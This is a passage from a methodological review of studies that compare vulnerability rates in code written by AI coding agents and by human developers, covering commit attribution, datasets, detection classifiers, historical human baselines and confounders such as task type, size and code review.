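(They give the number of hand labels as 495, but these samples add up to 485.)

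The samples are small, so the 95% interval for type C in April 2026 runs from 73% to 94%. All eight errors in the October sample for that type came from a search for authors called "Claude", which is also an ordinary first name. The 92% for type D is only the share of files that really were an agent's configuration file. Of 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file, 63.6% also had commits with Claude's account or signature.

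A search can be precise and still miss most of an agent's commits. In the October 2025 snapshot, accounts and message signatures together identified 850,157 Claude Code commits. The account search, which made no errors in the hand check, found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. A study that used only bot accounts and called everything else human would put about 822,000 known Claude Code commits in the human group. Even the larger total is a minimum, because it excludes commits that carry no trace, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

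### Why pull requests and commits show different agents

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) is the main collection of agents' pull requests. It covers 932,791 pull requests from five agents in 116,211 repositories, up to 1 August 2025. For each one, the dataset gives the agent, title, description, dates and whether the project merged it. A curated subset of 33,596 pull requests, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, adds the commits, diffs, review comments and an automatic label for the type of task. Security studies mostly need this subset because the full set lacks the code changes.

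Khosravani and Mockus compared AIDev with their own commit counts. The table also includes the curated subset, with figures from *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026).

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | In the curated subset | Commits in the census |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 21,799 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 4,970 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 1,541 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 4,827 | 215,998 |
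| Claude Code | 5,137 | 459 | 850,157 |

Codex accounts for 87% of the pull requests and almost none of the commits, while the pattern for Claude Code is nearly the reverse. The difference comes from how people use the agents. Codex's cloud version submits its work as pull requests, and when maintainers squash these, the agent's name disappears from the commits. Bodkin and colleagues note that the terminal version of Codex leaves no trackable metadata by default, so neither method is likely to find its work. Claude Code mostly commits directly and signs the commit message. According to Robbes and colleagues, its workflow did not include pull requests until 29 September 2025, two months after AIDev's data end.

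Few repositories appear in both AIDev and the commit search. The commit search found Codex in 37 of the 84,704 repositories where AIDev records it. AIDev misses 79% of the repositories where the commit search found Claude Code during the same months.

The two datasets also contain different kinds of work. In AIDev, 43.0% of agents' pull requests add new features, against 29.4% of human ones. Among direct commits, 55.4% of Claude Code's are bug fixes, against 41.8% of human commits in the same projects. Devin appears in both datasets, so comparing its work across them holds the agent constant. Features make up 45% of its pull requests but 21% of its commits, while fixes make up 27% of its pull requests and 46% of its commits. Khosravani and Mockus conclude that the way people deploy an agent determines what work it appears to do. However, part of the difference could arise because one dataset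 counts pull requests and the other counts commits. A pull request that adds a feature often contains one commit for the feature and several that repair it, so the same work would count as a feature in one dataset and mostly as fixes in the other.

Findings about "agents" in AIDev are mostly about Codex in the summer of 2025. The curated subset has only 459 pull requests from Claude Code, too few to measure an uncommon flaw precisely. If 5% of them (23) contained the flaw, the 95% interval would run from about 3% to 7%.

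### How much AI involvement developers disclose

The 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most widely used open-source packages are important for security because so much other software depends on them. In the year to 29 July 2026, 17,279 of their 589,798 non-merge commits (2.93%) carried an explicit sign of AI involvement: an agent as author or committer, an AI co-author, an "Assisted-By" trailer naming an AI tool, or a tool's own signature. The monthly share rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026.

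These figures are a lower bound because they leave out undisclosed agent use. Of the 353 repositories with instruction files for agents, 125 had no disclosed commit during the year. The trend also depends on which tools sign commits by default. Commits with a Claude Code trailer rose from 97 in December to 2,037 in March, which accounts for most of the increase in those months. If developers had switched as quickly to a tool that doesn't sign commits, the disclosed share would not have changed.

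### Judging the code itself

A classifier looks for signs that AI wrote the code, so it could in principle detect AI use that nobody disclosed, but early attempts worked poorly. *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code* (2024) found that detectors built for prose did poorly on code, and that a leading code detector did not generalize to other languages, tasks and models.

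Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, combined five prose detectors into a classifier for AI-written code. To choose, weight and test the detectors, they assembled about 80,000 files. Half were human code committed to GitHub between 2008 and 2010, long before language models could write programs. Eleven language models wrote the other half in response to 165 set tasks. The classifier labels a file AI-written if the most precise detector's confidence exceeds 0.9. Otherwise, it averages the scores of all five detectors, giving the most precise one double weight, and labels the file AI-written if the average is at least 0.53. Wang and colleagues applied the classifier to the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects from 2022 to mid-2025 and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs.

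On files set aside for testing, the classifier had a precision of 0.716 and a recall of 0.722. The test set is half human and half AI, so these two numbers also give the share of human files that it wrongly calls AI:

false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision = 0.722 × 0.284 / 0.716 ≈ 0.29

In the real projects, the classifier labelled 25% of Java files and 27% of C files as AI-written. Both shares are below 29%, so people could have written all of those files. The paper uses the same labels to compare vulnerabilities in AI-written and human-written code.

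The classifier could also be responding to the age or style of the code. The five detectors were not trained on the old files, so they can't have learned from those files that old code is human. But the test can't show whether they mistake modern human code for AI code, because every human file in it is at least 11 years older than any code in the main study. The test's AI and human files also differ in subject, with web and application code making up 56% of the AI files and 26% of the human ones.

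Two results suggest that this is a real problem. TypeScript has the highest AI share of any language, at 45%, but Microsoft released it in 2012, so the test set contains no human TypeScript. C#, which the test set does include, has almost as high a share, so the missing language can't be the whole explanation. The classifier also puts AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of that November. Running the classifier on code from 2015 to 2019 would test it directly, since any code it labeled as AI-written would be a false positive. Wang and colleagues state that they deliberately did no extensive error analysis of the classifier.

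In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on human Python functions from 2018 and AI-written functions that did the same jobs. They added human functions from later years because programming styles change. They estimate that AI wrote none of US developers' Python functions in 2020 and about 30% by the end of 2024.

Comments in the code are another source of labels, and they remain after commits are squashed. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". They filtered the results with fixed rules and a language model, which left 19,816 files. In hand checks, 88 of 100 files accepted by the rules were correctly labeled, as were 85 of 100 accepted by the model. For comparison, they chose "human" files of the same language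 and similar size from the same repositories. Some of these files may also contain AI-generated code, because a developer who credits ChatGPT in one file may have used it in another without saying so.

### What hidden agent work does to the ratio

Suppose agents introduce vulnerabilities at twice the human rate, and 30% of the commits in a study's "human" group are really unlabelled agent work. If the true human rate is 1, the group's rate is

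0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3

The study divides 2 by 1.3 and reports a ratio of 1.54. In general, if R is the true ratio and h is the hidden share of agent work in the human group,

observed ratio = R / (1 + h × (R − 1))

If 10% of the code in the human group is actually agent work, a true agent-to-human vulnerability ratio of 2 would appear as 1.82. If 50% is, it would appear as 1.33. When the hidden share is h, the observed ratio can't exceed 1/h, so with a 30% share it stays below about 3.3 however often agents introduce vulnerabilities.

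This assumes that hidden agent commits are as risky as labelled ones. If developers who remove the signatures also review less carefully, the hidden commits could be riskier. At five times the true human rate, they would raise the human group's measured rate to 0.7 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2 times the true one, and the labelled agents, at 2 times, would look slightly safer than people.

A classifier's mistakes mix human and agent code in both groups. Suppose agents wrote 30% of a project's files and again introduced twice as many vulnerabilities per file as people. With the error rates that Wang and colleagues measured, people would have written nearly half of the files labelled AI, and agents would have written 14% of those labelled human. The measured ratio would be 1.33 instead of 2.

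No study has measured h for coding agents. The 30% that Daniotti and colleagues found for 2024 includes autocomplete and code copied from chatbots, so it shows only that a hidden share of this size is plausible. AIDev's human comparison set may also include hidden agent work. Its 6,618 pull requests date from January to June 2025, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), and developers were already using agents then. Code from 2020 would contain no agent work, but people have had years longer to find its flaws. A study can at least report what its ratio would be for several values of h and label unsigned commits in projects with agent files as "unknown" instead of "human".

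### Code with more than one author

Even a correct label may not identify who wrote the vulnerable line. In the web shop, an agent might have written a safe search query, which the developer replaced with the vulnerable one before letting the agent commit the result. The commit would carry the agent's trailer, so a study that relies on trailers would attribute the vulnerability to the agent.

An agent may sign code it had no part in writing, for instance when it only handles Git for the developer. Khosravani and Mockus judged that agents mainly wrote 139 of 146 correctly matched type B commits, and that the other 7 were human commits with an agent's trailer. They based this on the commit message and the project, which can't show who typed each line, so they advise reading such commits as "agent-touched".

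When an agent edits human code, a study may wrongly attribute a flaw to the agent because it reformatted the line. An agent may also copy an unsafe query from a handler that a person wrote earlier. In that case the agent introduced the new flaw, although it might not have done so in a project with safer code.

How a study treats mixed commits can decide its result. Suppose 10,000 commits in an invented project divide as follows.

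| | Commits | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 5,000 | 50 |
| Both | 3,000 | 60 |
| Agent only | 2,000 | 20 |

If every commit an agent contributed to counts as an agent commit, agents have 80 vulnerabilities in 5,000 commits and humans have 50 in 5,000, so the agents' rate is 1.6 times the humans' rate. If only commits written entirely by an agent count as agent commits and all others count as human, agents have 20 in 2,000 and humans have 110 in 8,000, and the ratio falls to 0.73. Leaving out the mixed commits makes the two rates equal.

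The first rule suits a manager who wants to know what happens when developers start using agents, because the results will include mixed work. To find out whether the agent itself writes less secure code than a person, researchers need a record of who wrote each line, as in the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. Public repositories rarely contain such a record. Most studies of them use something close to the first rule, because a trailer or bot account marks the whole commit and a label marks the whole pull request.

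## How often human developers introduce vulnerabilities

People wrote practically all code before coding agents existed, so studies of that code didn't need authorship labels. Across these studies, about 1 to 74 of every 1,000 changes introduced vulnerabilities.

### The published figures

Most of these studies start from known vulnerabilities and trace them back to the commits that contributed to them. *When a Patch Goes Bad* (Meneely, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2013) did this by hand for 68 vulnerabilities in the widely used Apache HTTP Server and found 124 such commits, spread over 17 years. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of commits.

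In *VCCFinder*, Perl, Dechand and colleagues (2015) used `git blame` to trace 718 CVEs in 66 C and C++ projects to 640 commits. In a hand-checked sample of 96, three were wrong. Iannone and colleagues traced their 3,663 vulnerabilities to 12,256 commits. Their 1,096 projects averaged 10,214 commits each, about 11.2 million in total.

*Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) looks at an earlier stage, when colleagues review a change before merging it. It identified 413 vulnerable changes among 267,046 review requests from 10 open-source projects.

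The highest rate comes from *Predicting Likely-Vulnerable Code Changes* (Yim, 2024), a Google study of the part of Android that processes audio and video. From 2015 to 2021, an average of 7.4% of the changes that developers reviewed and merged there introduced a vulnerability. In the first year of data, 585 of 8,038 changes did.

*Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) counted 19,202 CVE records and 1,508,451 commits for the Linux kernel up to November 2026. The rates below come from dividing the published counts.

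| Study | Code | How the flaws came to light | Introducing changes per 1,000 | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meneely and colleagues | Apache HTTP Server, 17 years | Known vulnerabilities | No total | No total |
| *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* | 10 open-source projects, to 2014 | Code review | 1.5 | |
| Iannone and colleagues | 1,096 GitHub projects, to 2020 | CVEs | 1.1 | 0.3 |
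| Perl and colleagues | 66 C/C++ projects, to 2014 | CVEs | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Yim | Android media code, first year | CVEs, after heavy testing | 73 | About 10 |
| Beale | Linux kernel, to 2026 | CVEs, broadly defined | | 13 |

The changes are review requests in the 2014 review study, reviewed and merged changes in Yim's and commits in the others.

The kernel figure does not measure the share of commits that introduced a flaw, since one commit can introduce many. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* traces many kernel CVEs to a single commit from April 2005, when Linus Torvalds moved the existing code into Git without its history. The figure also does not measure the current rate of fixes. In 2024 and 2025, kernel developers fixed about 3,000 CVEs a year and made roughly 88,000 commits a year, or 34 fixes per 1,000 commits, but most of those flaws dated from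 earlier years.

The rate from Perl and colleagues may be too high. Their average vulnerability-introducing commit came from a repository with 282,171 commits, which is more than the 170,860 they report across all 66 projects, so the dataset must leave out part of at least one large project's history. Including the missing commits would lower the rate, unless they introduced vulnerabilities at least as often as the rest.

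Rates per line are less common. Perl and colleagues report average commit sizes that imply about 12.3 million added lines, or 0.06 CVEs per 1,000 lines added. The kernel has just under 0.5 CVEs per 1,000 lines, but this rate is based on the 40 million lines it has now, not on all the lines developers ever added.

### Why the figures differ so much

Part of the gap comes from how many changes researchers attribute each vulnerability to. Yim identified 551 changes that introduced 77 CVEs in the Android media code, about seven per CVE. Counting one change per CVE would reduce the first-year rate from 73 per 1,000 to about 10. Perl and colleagues mostly attributed each CVE to one commit, and some of those commits introduced several CVEs.

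The measured rate also depends on what counts as a vulnerability. In February 2024, the Linux kernel project began assigning its own CVEs, giving one to almost any fix for a weakness or unexpected result. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* reports that this raised the number of kernel CVEs by an order of magnitude. The same code would therefore have had a much lower vulnerability rate under the old practice.

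A flaw that a reviewer catches before merging normally gets no CVE, so code review and CVEs capture largely different flaws. Neither count alone shows how often people write vulnerable code. Comparing agents' flaws before review with people's flaws after review would be biased against the agents.

Projects also differ in how thoroughly people search them for vulnerabilities. Yim chose Android's media code because it had the most fixed vulnerabilities, after extensive fuzzing. It accounted for 78 fixes in the first year, nearly half of all those in Android's system layer. Vulnerability rates also vary by language. Android's native components, mostly written in languages such as C and C++, were about 5.8 times as likely to contain CVEs as its Java programs and configuration files. Yim attributes this to Java's built-in protections and the inspection of apps, but early security testing also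 concentrated on native media code.

The rate also depends on the age of the code. In the data from Perl and colleagues, 4.6 of every 1,000 commits made through 2010 introduced a known vulnerability, compared with 2.8 of every 1,000 made from 2011 to 2014. Developers may have become more careful, but people had also had less time to find flaws in the later commits.

### What known vulnerabilities can and cannot show

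A study based on CVEs counts only the vulnerabilities that pass through several filters:

known rate = true rate × share found × share given a CVE × share linked to a fix

If developers introduced 40 vulnerabilities per 1,000 commits, but only half were discovered, half of those received a CVE, and half of the CVEs linked to a fixing commit, a study that relied on those links would count only 5. Perl and colleagues therefore call the 169,502 commits they didn't link to a vulnerability "unclassified" instead of safe.

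The number of valid CVEs is therefore a lower bound on the number of vulnerabilities in the projects studied. The number of commits traced as the source of a vulnerability could be too high or too low, because tracers flag some commits that introduced no vulnerability and miss some that did. Correcting for the 68% precision of Iannone and colleagues' tracing lowers their rate from 1.1 to about 0.7 per 1,000, which still excludes the introducing commits that the tracer missed.

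Iannone and colleagues selected only projects with a known vulnerability, so even a valid lower bound for those projects may be too high for software in general. If 1,000 known vulnerabilities are distributed at random among 1,000 projects with 1,000 commits each, about 368 projects will have none. A researcher who selects only the other 632 will still count all 1,000 vulnerabilities, and will calculate a rate of 1.6 per 1,000 commits instead of 1.

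Some datasets cannot be used to estimate how often developers introduce vulnerabilities, because researchers chose the proportion of vulnerable commits. For example, a researcher training a program to recognise vulnerable commits might collect 1,000 of them and add 1,000 harmless ones.

### What makes a human change riskier

Commit size is the best-supported risk factor. Beale found that the median Linux kernel commit that introduced a CVE changed 156 lines, compared with 15 for an ordinary commit. Perl and colleagues found that commits that introduced vulnerabilities added an average of 306 lines, compared with 72 for other commits. Their test statistic implies that a randomly chosen commit from the first group added more lines than one from the second about 81% of the time. Meneely and colleagues found more than twice as much changed code in commits that contributed to vulnerabilities,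 even after adjusting for the amount of existing code.

Errors in tracing vulnerabilities to commits may exaggerate this effect, because a commit that wrote many lines is more likely to be blamed by mistake. All three errors that Perl and colleagues found involved very large commits. Size is also an imperfect warning sign. In the Android media code, most vulnerable changes were small or medium-sized, and some of the largest changes were repetitive edits that carried little risk.

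Risk may also grow more slowly than size. Beale measured this for all recorded bugs in the kernel, which include vulnerabilities but are mostly ordinary bugs. Among commits that were themselves bug fixes, those of 6 to 10 lines needed an average of 0.057 follow-up fixes within two years, and those of 81 to 160 lines needed 0.351. The larger fixes were about 14 times as long but needed only six times as many repairs. The general pattern is approximately

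expected follow-up fixes ∝ (lines changed)^0.7

The size of a change matters when comparing people with agents, whose changes are often longer. If the kernel pattern applied to the median pull requests in Kraishan's sample (495 lines for Claude Code and 52 for people), the difference in size alone would give Claude Code nearly five times as many repairs per pull request but only half as many per line.

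Meneely and colleagues also found that commits by developers new to the code were twice as likely to contribute to a vulnerability. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* found that changes by less experienced contributors were 1.8 to 24 times as likely to be vulnerable. More experienced contributors still wrote most of the vulnerable changes in that study, which can happen because they write most of the code. For example, if they make 9,000 changes with 1 vulnerability per 1,000, and less experienced contributors make 1,000 changes with 3 per 1,000, the experienced group introduces 9 of the 12 vulnerabilities.

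Perl and colleagues' evidence on experience is harder to interpret. Developers whose commits introduced vulnerabilities had written an average of 5% of their project's commits, compared with 15% for developers of other commits. But the commits that introduced vulnerabilities also came from larger projects, with an average of 525 contributors instead of 237. An experienced developer in a large project may still have written only a small share of its commits.

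Iannone and colleagues measured experience by the time since a developer's first commit to the project. Newcomers wrote 43% of the commits that contributed to vulnerabilities, and experts wrote 40%. The researchers did not count how many harmless commits each group wrote, so these percentages don't show whether the two groups are equally risky.

The same gap weakens the evidence on workload. Developers with a high workload made 59% of the contributing commits, but the study defines workload by how many commits a developer had made in the previous 30 days, relative to others in the project. Developers who commit often make a large share of all commits, so their commits may be no riskier than anyone else's.

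Iannone and colleagues labelled 37% of the commits that contributed to a vulnerability as bug fixes, 31% as new features, 28% as enhancements and 19% as refactoring, with some commits in several groups. A rate can be calculated only for refactoring, because the other types lack a usable count of total commits. About 0.7 per 1,000 refactoring commits contributed to a vulnerability, compared with 1.1 per 1,000 commits overall. Refactoring can still introduce vulnerabilities, as when renaming a variable in the Linux kernel's display code introduced CVE-2025-21941.

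Fixes can also be faulty. Beale cites Li and Paxson's estimate that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and 5% broke something else. He found that fixes for bugs of all kinds needed 1.14 times as many follow-up fixes as ordinary kernel commits of the same size and age.

Evidence is mixed on whether developers introduce more vulnerabilities close to a release. Bosu, Carver and colleagues identified 60 vulnerable changes in Android and found that developers were more likely to write them before a release (*When Are OSS Developers More Likely to Introduce Vulnerable Code Changes?*). Iannone and colleagues found that 60% of the commits that contributed to vulnerabilities came more than a month before a release. Both results could be true, since most commits of any kind may fall outside the last month.

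### Why past human rates are the wrong baseline for agents

The human rates in these studies can't be fairly compared with new counts for agents, because the rate of discovery has changed too much. Beale estimates that by the third quarter of 2026, people were fixing kernel code more than six months old at about three times the historical rate for its age, after allowing for better record-keeping. Beale attributes the increase to better detection and considers AI a likely cause, although the evidence is circumstantial.

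The increase was larger for security fixes. In the year to September 2025, developers made about 500 CVE fixes per quarter to kernel code more than six months old. In the third quarter of 2026 they made about 3,100.

The change also depended on the age of the code. The next table covers repairs to earlier bug fixes, again for bugs of all kinds. One "fix-year" is one fix present in the kernel for one year.

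| Age of the earlier fix | Repairs per 1,000 fix-years, 2025 | May–September 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 days | 275 | 133 | 0.5 |
| 30–180 days | 69 | 72 | 1.0 |
| 180 days to 1 year | 23 | 52 | 2.3 |
| 1–3 years | 9.7 | 31 | 3.2 |

Suppose a study compared human commits observed in 2025 with agent commits of the same age observed in mid-2026. If these ratios applied and both groups wrote equally good code, agents would appear about three times as bad for code aged one to three years and twice as good for code less than a month old. The drop for the newest fixes might partly reflect better fixes in 2026, as Beale notes, but it could also reflect a shift in people's attention to older code.

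Developers and the way they work have also changed. Someone deciding whether to give a task to an agent needs to know how a developer would do it today, with current libraries, automated checks and review. But many developers now use AI, so a current rate would mix human and AI-assisted work. Kernel maintainers reported that about 10% of commits in one 2026 development cycle carried a tag declaring AI assistance, and that actual use was "far more widespread". A rate from 2014 avoids this problem, but it predates current libraries, checks and review.

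### Planning a study with the old rates

Historical rates are useful for estimating how much data a new comparison needs. Assume equal numbers of agent and human commits, independent vulnerabilities and a true rate ratio of R. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of human vulnerabilities required is

7.85 × (1 + 1/R) / (ln R)²

A study needs about 25 human vulnerabilities to detect a difference if agents introduce twice as many, and about 80 if they introduce 1.5 times as many. Dividing these numbers by the human rate of vulnerabilities per commit gives the number of human commits needed.

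| Human rate per 1,000 commits | Commits per group, R = 2 | Commits per group, R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (Iannone and colleagues) | 22,000 | 72,000 |
| 3.7 (Perl and colleagues) | 6,600 | 22,000 |
| 73 (Yim) | 340 | 1,100 |

A study of recent code would need more commits than the table shows, because the historical rates include flaws that took years to find. If only about 22% of flaws are found within a year, as the average lifetime in Alexopoulos and colleagues' data implies, the 22,000 commits per group in the middle row could rise to roughly 100,000. AIDev's curated subset has only 459 Claude Code pull requests. If each counts as one commit, then at 3.7 vulnerabilities per 1,000 commits they would contain about two known vulnerabilities, even after many years.

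Comparing a study's rate with the older ones can also reveal that they count different things. Kraishan found scanner warnings in 4.6% of human pull requests, or 46 per 1,000, which is about 12 times the rate of CVE-introducing commits in Perl and colleagues' data. That is plausible for warnings in whole pull requests but would be surprisingly high for confirmed vulnerabilities in ordinary projects. Researchers who found 46 CVEs per 1,000 human commits should check whether their tracer attributes each flaw to several commits, as in the Android data, or whether they chose projects that had been searched unusually thoroughly for vulnerabilities.

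## Designing a fair comparison

Agents and people often work on different tasks, in different projects and under different review. The ratio of their vulnerability rates could therefore mislead even if a study found every vulnerability, traced it correctly and identified its author. The study's purpose determines which of these differences it should remove.

### Three questions and their comparison groups

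Someone deciding whether to let an agent work unattended needs to know how secure its code is before review. The right comparison is with unreviewed code that developers wrote for the same tasks without AI. A maintainer deciding whether to accept agents' pull requests needs to know which vulnerabilities reviewers miss, so the right comparison is between merged agent changes and merged human changes. A manager deciding whether a team should adopt agents needs to compare the total number of vulnerabilities in all the code merged by a team that uses agents with the total for a similar team that doesn't.

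An invented team's first year with agents shows how far the answers can differ.

| Author | Pull requests submitted | Of these, vulnerable | Pull requests merged | Of these, vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 20 | 800 | 12 |
| Agents | 1,000 | 40 | 600 | 9 |

Before review, 4% of the agents' pull requests and 2% of the people's are vulnerable, a ratio of 2. After review, 1.5% of each group's are vulnerable, a ratio of 1. The team merged 21 vulnerable pull requests in total. If a similar team without agents merged 14, the ratio for adopting agents is 1.5.

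Adopting agents can also affect the quality of human code. If people spend so much time reviewing agents' work that they check each other's less carefully, more vulnerabilities in human code get through. A comparison within the team would then make agents look better, even though their adoption led to the extra vulnerabilities. Only a comparison with other teams can detect this effect.

### Differences in the work

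A confounder is something that affects both who writes a change and how likely the change is to be vulnerable. Furia and Torkar (2025), in *Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering*, point out that if a study has not measured a confounder, collecting more data only narrows the margin of error around the wrong answer.

The type of task is a confounder. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* sorted 9,428 agent pull requests in Python projects by topic, and the most common topics were documentation, dependency updates and tests. Such changes offer few chances to introduce an SQL injection vulnerability. The security sensitivity of the files is also a confounder. Suppose agents and people both introduce 10 vulnerabilities per 1,000 commits in code that handles logins and payments, and 1 per 1,000 elsewhere. If 10% of agent commits and 30% of human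 commits are in the sensitive code, the overall rates are 1.9 and 3.7 per 1,000. Agents then appear about half as risky, even though the two groups have the same vulnerability rate in each kind of code.

Stratification fixes this by calculating the rates separately for sensitive and other code. Both ratios are then 1. To get a single figure, researchers can weight both groups' rates by the same mix of work. Using the agents' mix shows how people would have done on the work that agents get.

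Stratification depends on accurate categories. The Python study's researchers checked 100 of their topic labels by hand and found that 87 were right. Keywords are a less reliable way to identify security-related work. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* searched agents' pull requests for security terms, and only half of the 2,598 matches were about security. For words such as "patch" and "token", the share was between 13% and 37%.

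Tasks can also differ within a category. Among pull requests that fix a vulnerability, the median description was 37 words long for Codex and 477 for Claude Code, which suggests that the two agents are asked to make different kinds of fixes. Researchers can reduce this problem by having someone rate each task's difficulty from the written request, without seeing who did the work.

### Projects, languages and dates

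Projects differ in how carefully people write, review and search the code, so most good designs compare agents and people within the same repository. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* divided each repository's period of agent use into quarters and sampled equal numbers of merged agent and human pull requests from each quarter, 2,275 of each in total.

Both the human and the agent pull requests have to come from the same set of repositories. Kraishan applied this rule to the human pull requests and capped the number from each repository, but only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests came from repositories that the two groups shared. At least one comparison with humans must have included some of the other agent pull requests, because it used 17,756 from Codex alone, which is more than the 9,750 from shared repositories.

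A statistical model can make the same-repository comparison with fixed effects, which give each project and each month its own baseline:

log(expected vulnerabilities) = log(exposure) + project baseline + month baseline + β × agent

Here "agent" is 1 for agent changes and 0 for human ones, and the rate ratio is e^β. A project with changes from only one group does not contribute to the estimate of β. The project baseline accounts for everything that is constant within a project, but not for differences in the work each group does there, such as when people maintain the login system and the agent updates the help pages.

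Researchers should match changes by the programming language of the edited files, not by the project's main language, because one project can contain several languages and the language affects which flaws are easy to write. For example, memory corruption bugs are easy to write in C and hard to write in Python. Differences between libraries will remain, since some database libraries separate commands from user input by default and others leave that to the programmer.

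The month baseline corrects for events that affect both groups, such as the release of a better scanner, but not for changes that affect only one, such as a new rule that someone must audit all agent code.

### Developers and models

Furia and Torkar use programmers' skill as their example of a confounder that repositories don't record. Skill plausibly affects code security. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Berens and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 159 developers in which more experienced programmers wrote more secure code, with or without AI help.

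A study can compare each developer's own commits with those the same developer made using an agent. This removes stable differences in skill between developers, but the comparison can still be biased if developers use the agent mainly for unfamiliar work. Unattended agents should be compared with whoever would otherwise have done the task, who may be a junior employee rather than the project's best programmer.

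When a study has no measure of skill, a sensitivity analysis can show how much it might matter. If a characteristic multiplies the risk by g, and applies to a share a of agent commits and a share b of human ones, it multiplies the measured ratio by

[1 + (g − 1) × a] / [1 + (g − 1) × b]

Suppose inexperienced developers introduce three times as many vulnerabilities per commit as experienced developers, and they steer 60% of the agent commits but write only 20% of the human ones. Inexperience alone would then make the vulnerability rate of agent commits about 1.57 times that of human commits, since (0.6 × 3 + 0.4) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8) = 2.2 / 1.4. It could therefore fully explain a measured ratio of 1.5, but not a ratio of 4.

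The agents change too, because a name such as Claude Code or Codex covers a series of models. Combining their results produces an average that may describe none of them. Researchers should report each agent separately and use release dates to divide its commits by model version. Even a single version behaves differently depending on its instructions. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied projects whose first visible AI tool was an agent. Warnings from a code-analysis tool rose 1.7 times as much in projects with no committed instructions for agents as in projects that had them. The instructions may not be the cause, because teams that write them may be more disciplined.

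An experiment can vary the instructions directly. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) gave two agents the same 100 specifications, each with and without a block of security requirements, and ran the same scans on all 400 resulting applications. This design separates the effect of the prompt from the effects of the task and the agent, but it can't compare agents with people because it has no human group.

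### When size is a confounder and when it is a consequence

Kraishan calls pull request size "the confound to watch" because the median Claude Code pull request is far longer than the median human one. The usual remedy is to compare changes of similar length. In Kraishan's data, the agents' code had a slightly lower density of security smells, but this difference came from the largest pull requests, and the four smaller size groups showed no difference.

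Whether a study should adjust for the size of changes depends on why the agents' changes are longer, as does the choice between dividing by commits and by lines. If people give agents larger tasks, size is a confounder and the study should adjust for it. If agents write more code for the same task, the extra code and its flaws result from using an agent, and adjusting for size hides them.

In the second case, size is a mediator, a step through which the cause has its effect. *Revisiting the size effect in software fault prediction models* (2021) explains that if an effect works entirely through a mediator, holding the mediator constant reduces the direct relationship to zero. Statisticians use the term "bad control" for a variable that a study should not adjust for. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020) analyse such variables in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*.

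Adjusting for the number of lines changed can favour agents. If agents write more code than people for the same feature, a 150-line change by an agent delivers a smaller feature than a 150-line change by a person. The agent is then being compared with a person who did a harder task.

Past research doesn't settle which case applies. *Does class size matter?* (2021) tested whether size acts as a mediator for ordinary defects and found no consistent pattern across software systems. Comparing the lengths of the changes can't settle it either, because both explanations predict the same lengths. A study needs a measure of the task that doesn't depend on the code, such as an estimate based on the written request.

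A study should report two ratios of vulnerabilities in agents' code to vulnerabilities in human developers' code. The first adjusts for the task but not for the number of lines, so it includes any harm from writing more code than necessary. The second also adjusts for lines, so it shows whether agents' code is less secure at equal length. If the first ratio is 1.8 and the second is 1.1, most of the difference comes from the extra code, provided the study measures the task well.

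### Review as a filter

Merged code is the joint product of its author and its reviewers. The ratio after review equals the ratio before review multiplied by

(share of vulnerable agent changes merged / share of all agent changes merged) / (share of vulnerable human changes merged / share of all human changes merged)

In the invented team, reviewers merged 22.5% of the vulnerable agent pull requests and 60% of all agent pull requests. For people, they merged 60% of the vulnerable ones and 80% overall. Dividing the first share by the second gives 0.375 for agents and 0.75 for people. The factor is therefore 0.375 / 0.75, or 0.5, which turns the ratio of 2 in submitted code into a ratio of 1 in merged code. If reviewers merged vulnerable and safe changes equally often, the factor would be 1 and the two ratios would be the same.

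*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* measured how often maintainers merged security-related pull requests, those mainly intended to prevent, find or repair a security problem. They merged 61.5% of agents' security-related pull requests and 77.3% of agents' other pull requests, a gap of 15.8 percentage points. In the repositories where agents had submitted security-related pull requests, maintainers merged 79.2% of people's security-related pull requests and 83.5% of their other ones, a gap of 4.3 points. The paper interprets the larger gap for agents as extra scrutiny of their security work.

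Two of its own tables weaken that interpretation. The first divides the agents' pull requests by description length. Among those with short and medium descriptions, maintainers merged security-related pull requests slightly more often than others, and among those with long descriptions the gap was 6.8 points. Most security-related pull requests had long descriptions. The second table gives the gap for each agent.

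| Agent | Security-related merged | Others merged | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 58.6% | 73.6% | 15.0 |
| Copilot | 49.6% | 55.5% | 5.9 |
| Devin | 52.1% | 55.8% | 3.7 |
| Cursor | 76.5% | 74.5% | −2.0 |
| Codex | 86.6% | 85.8% | −0.8 |

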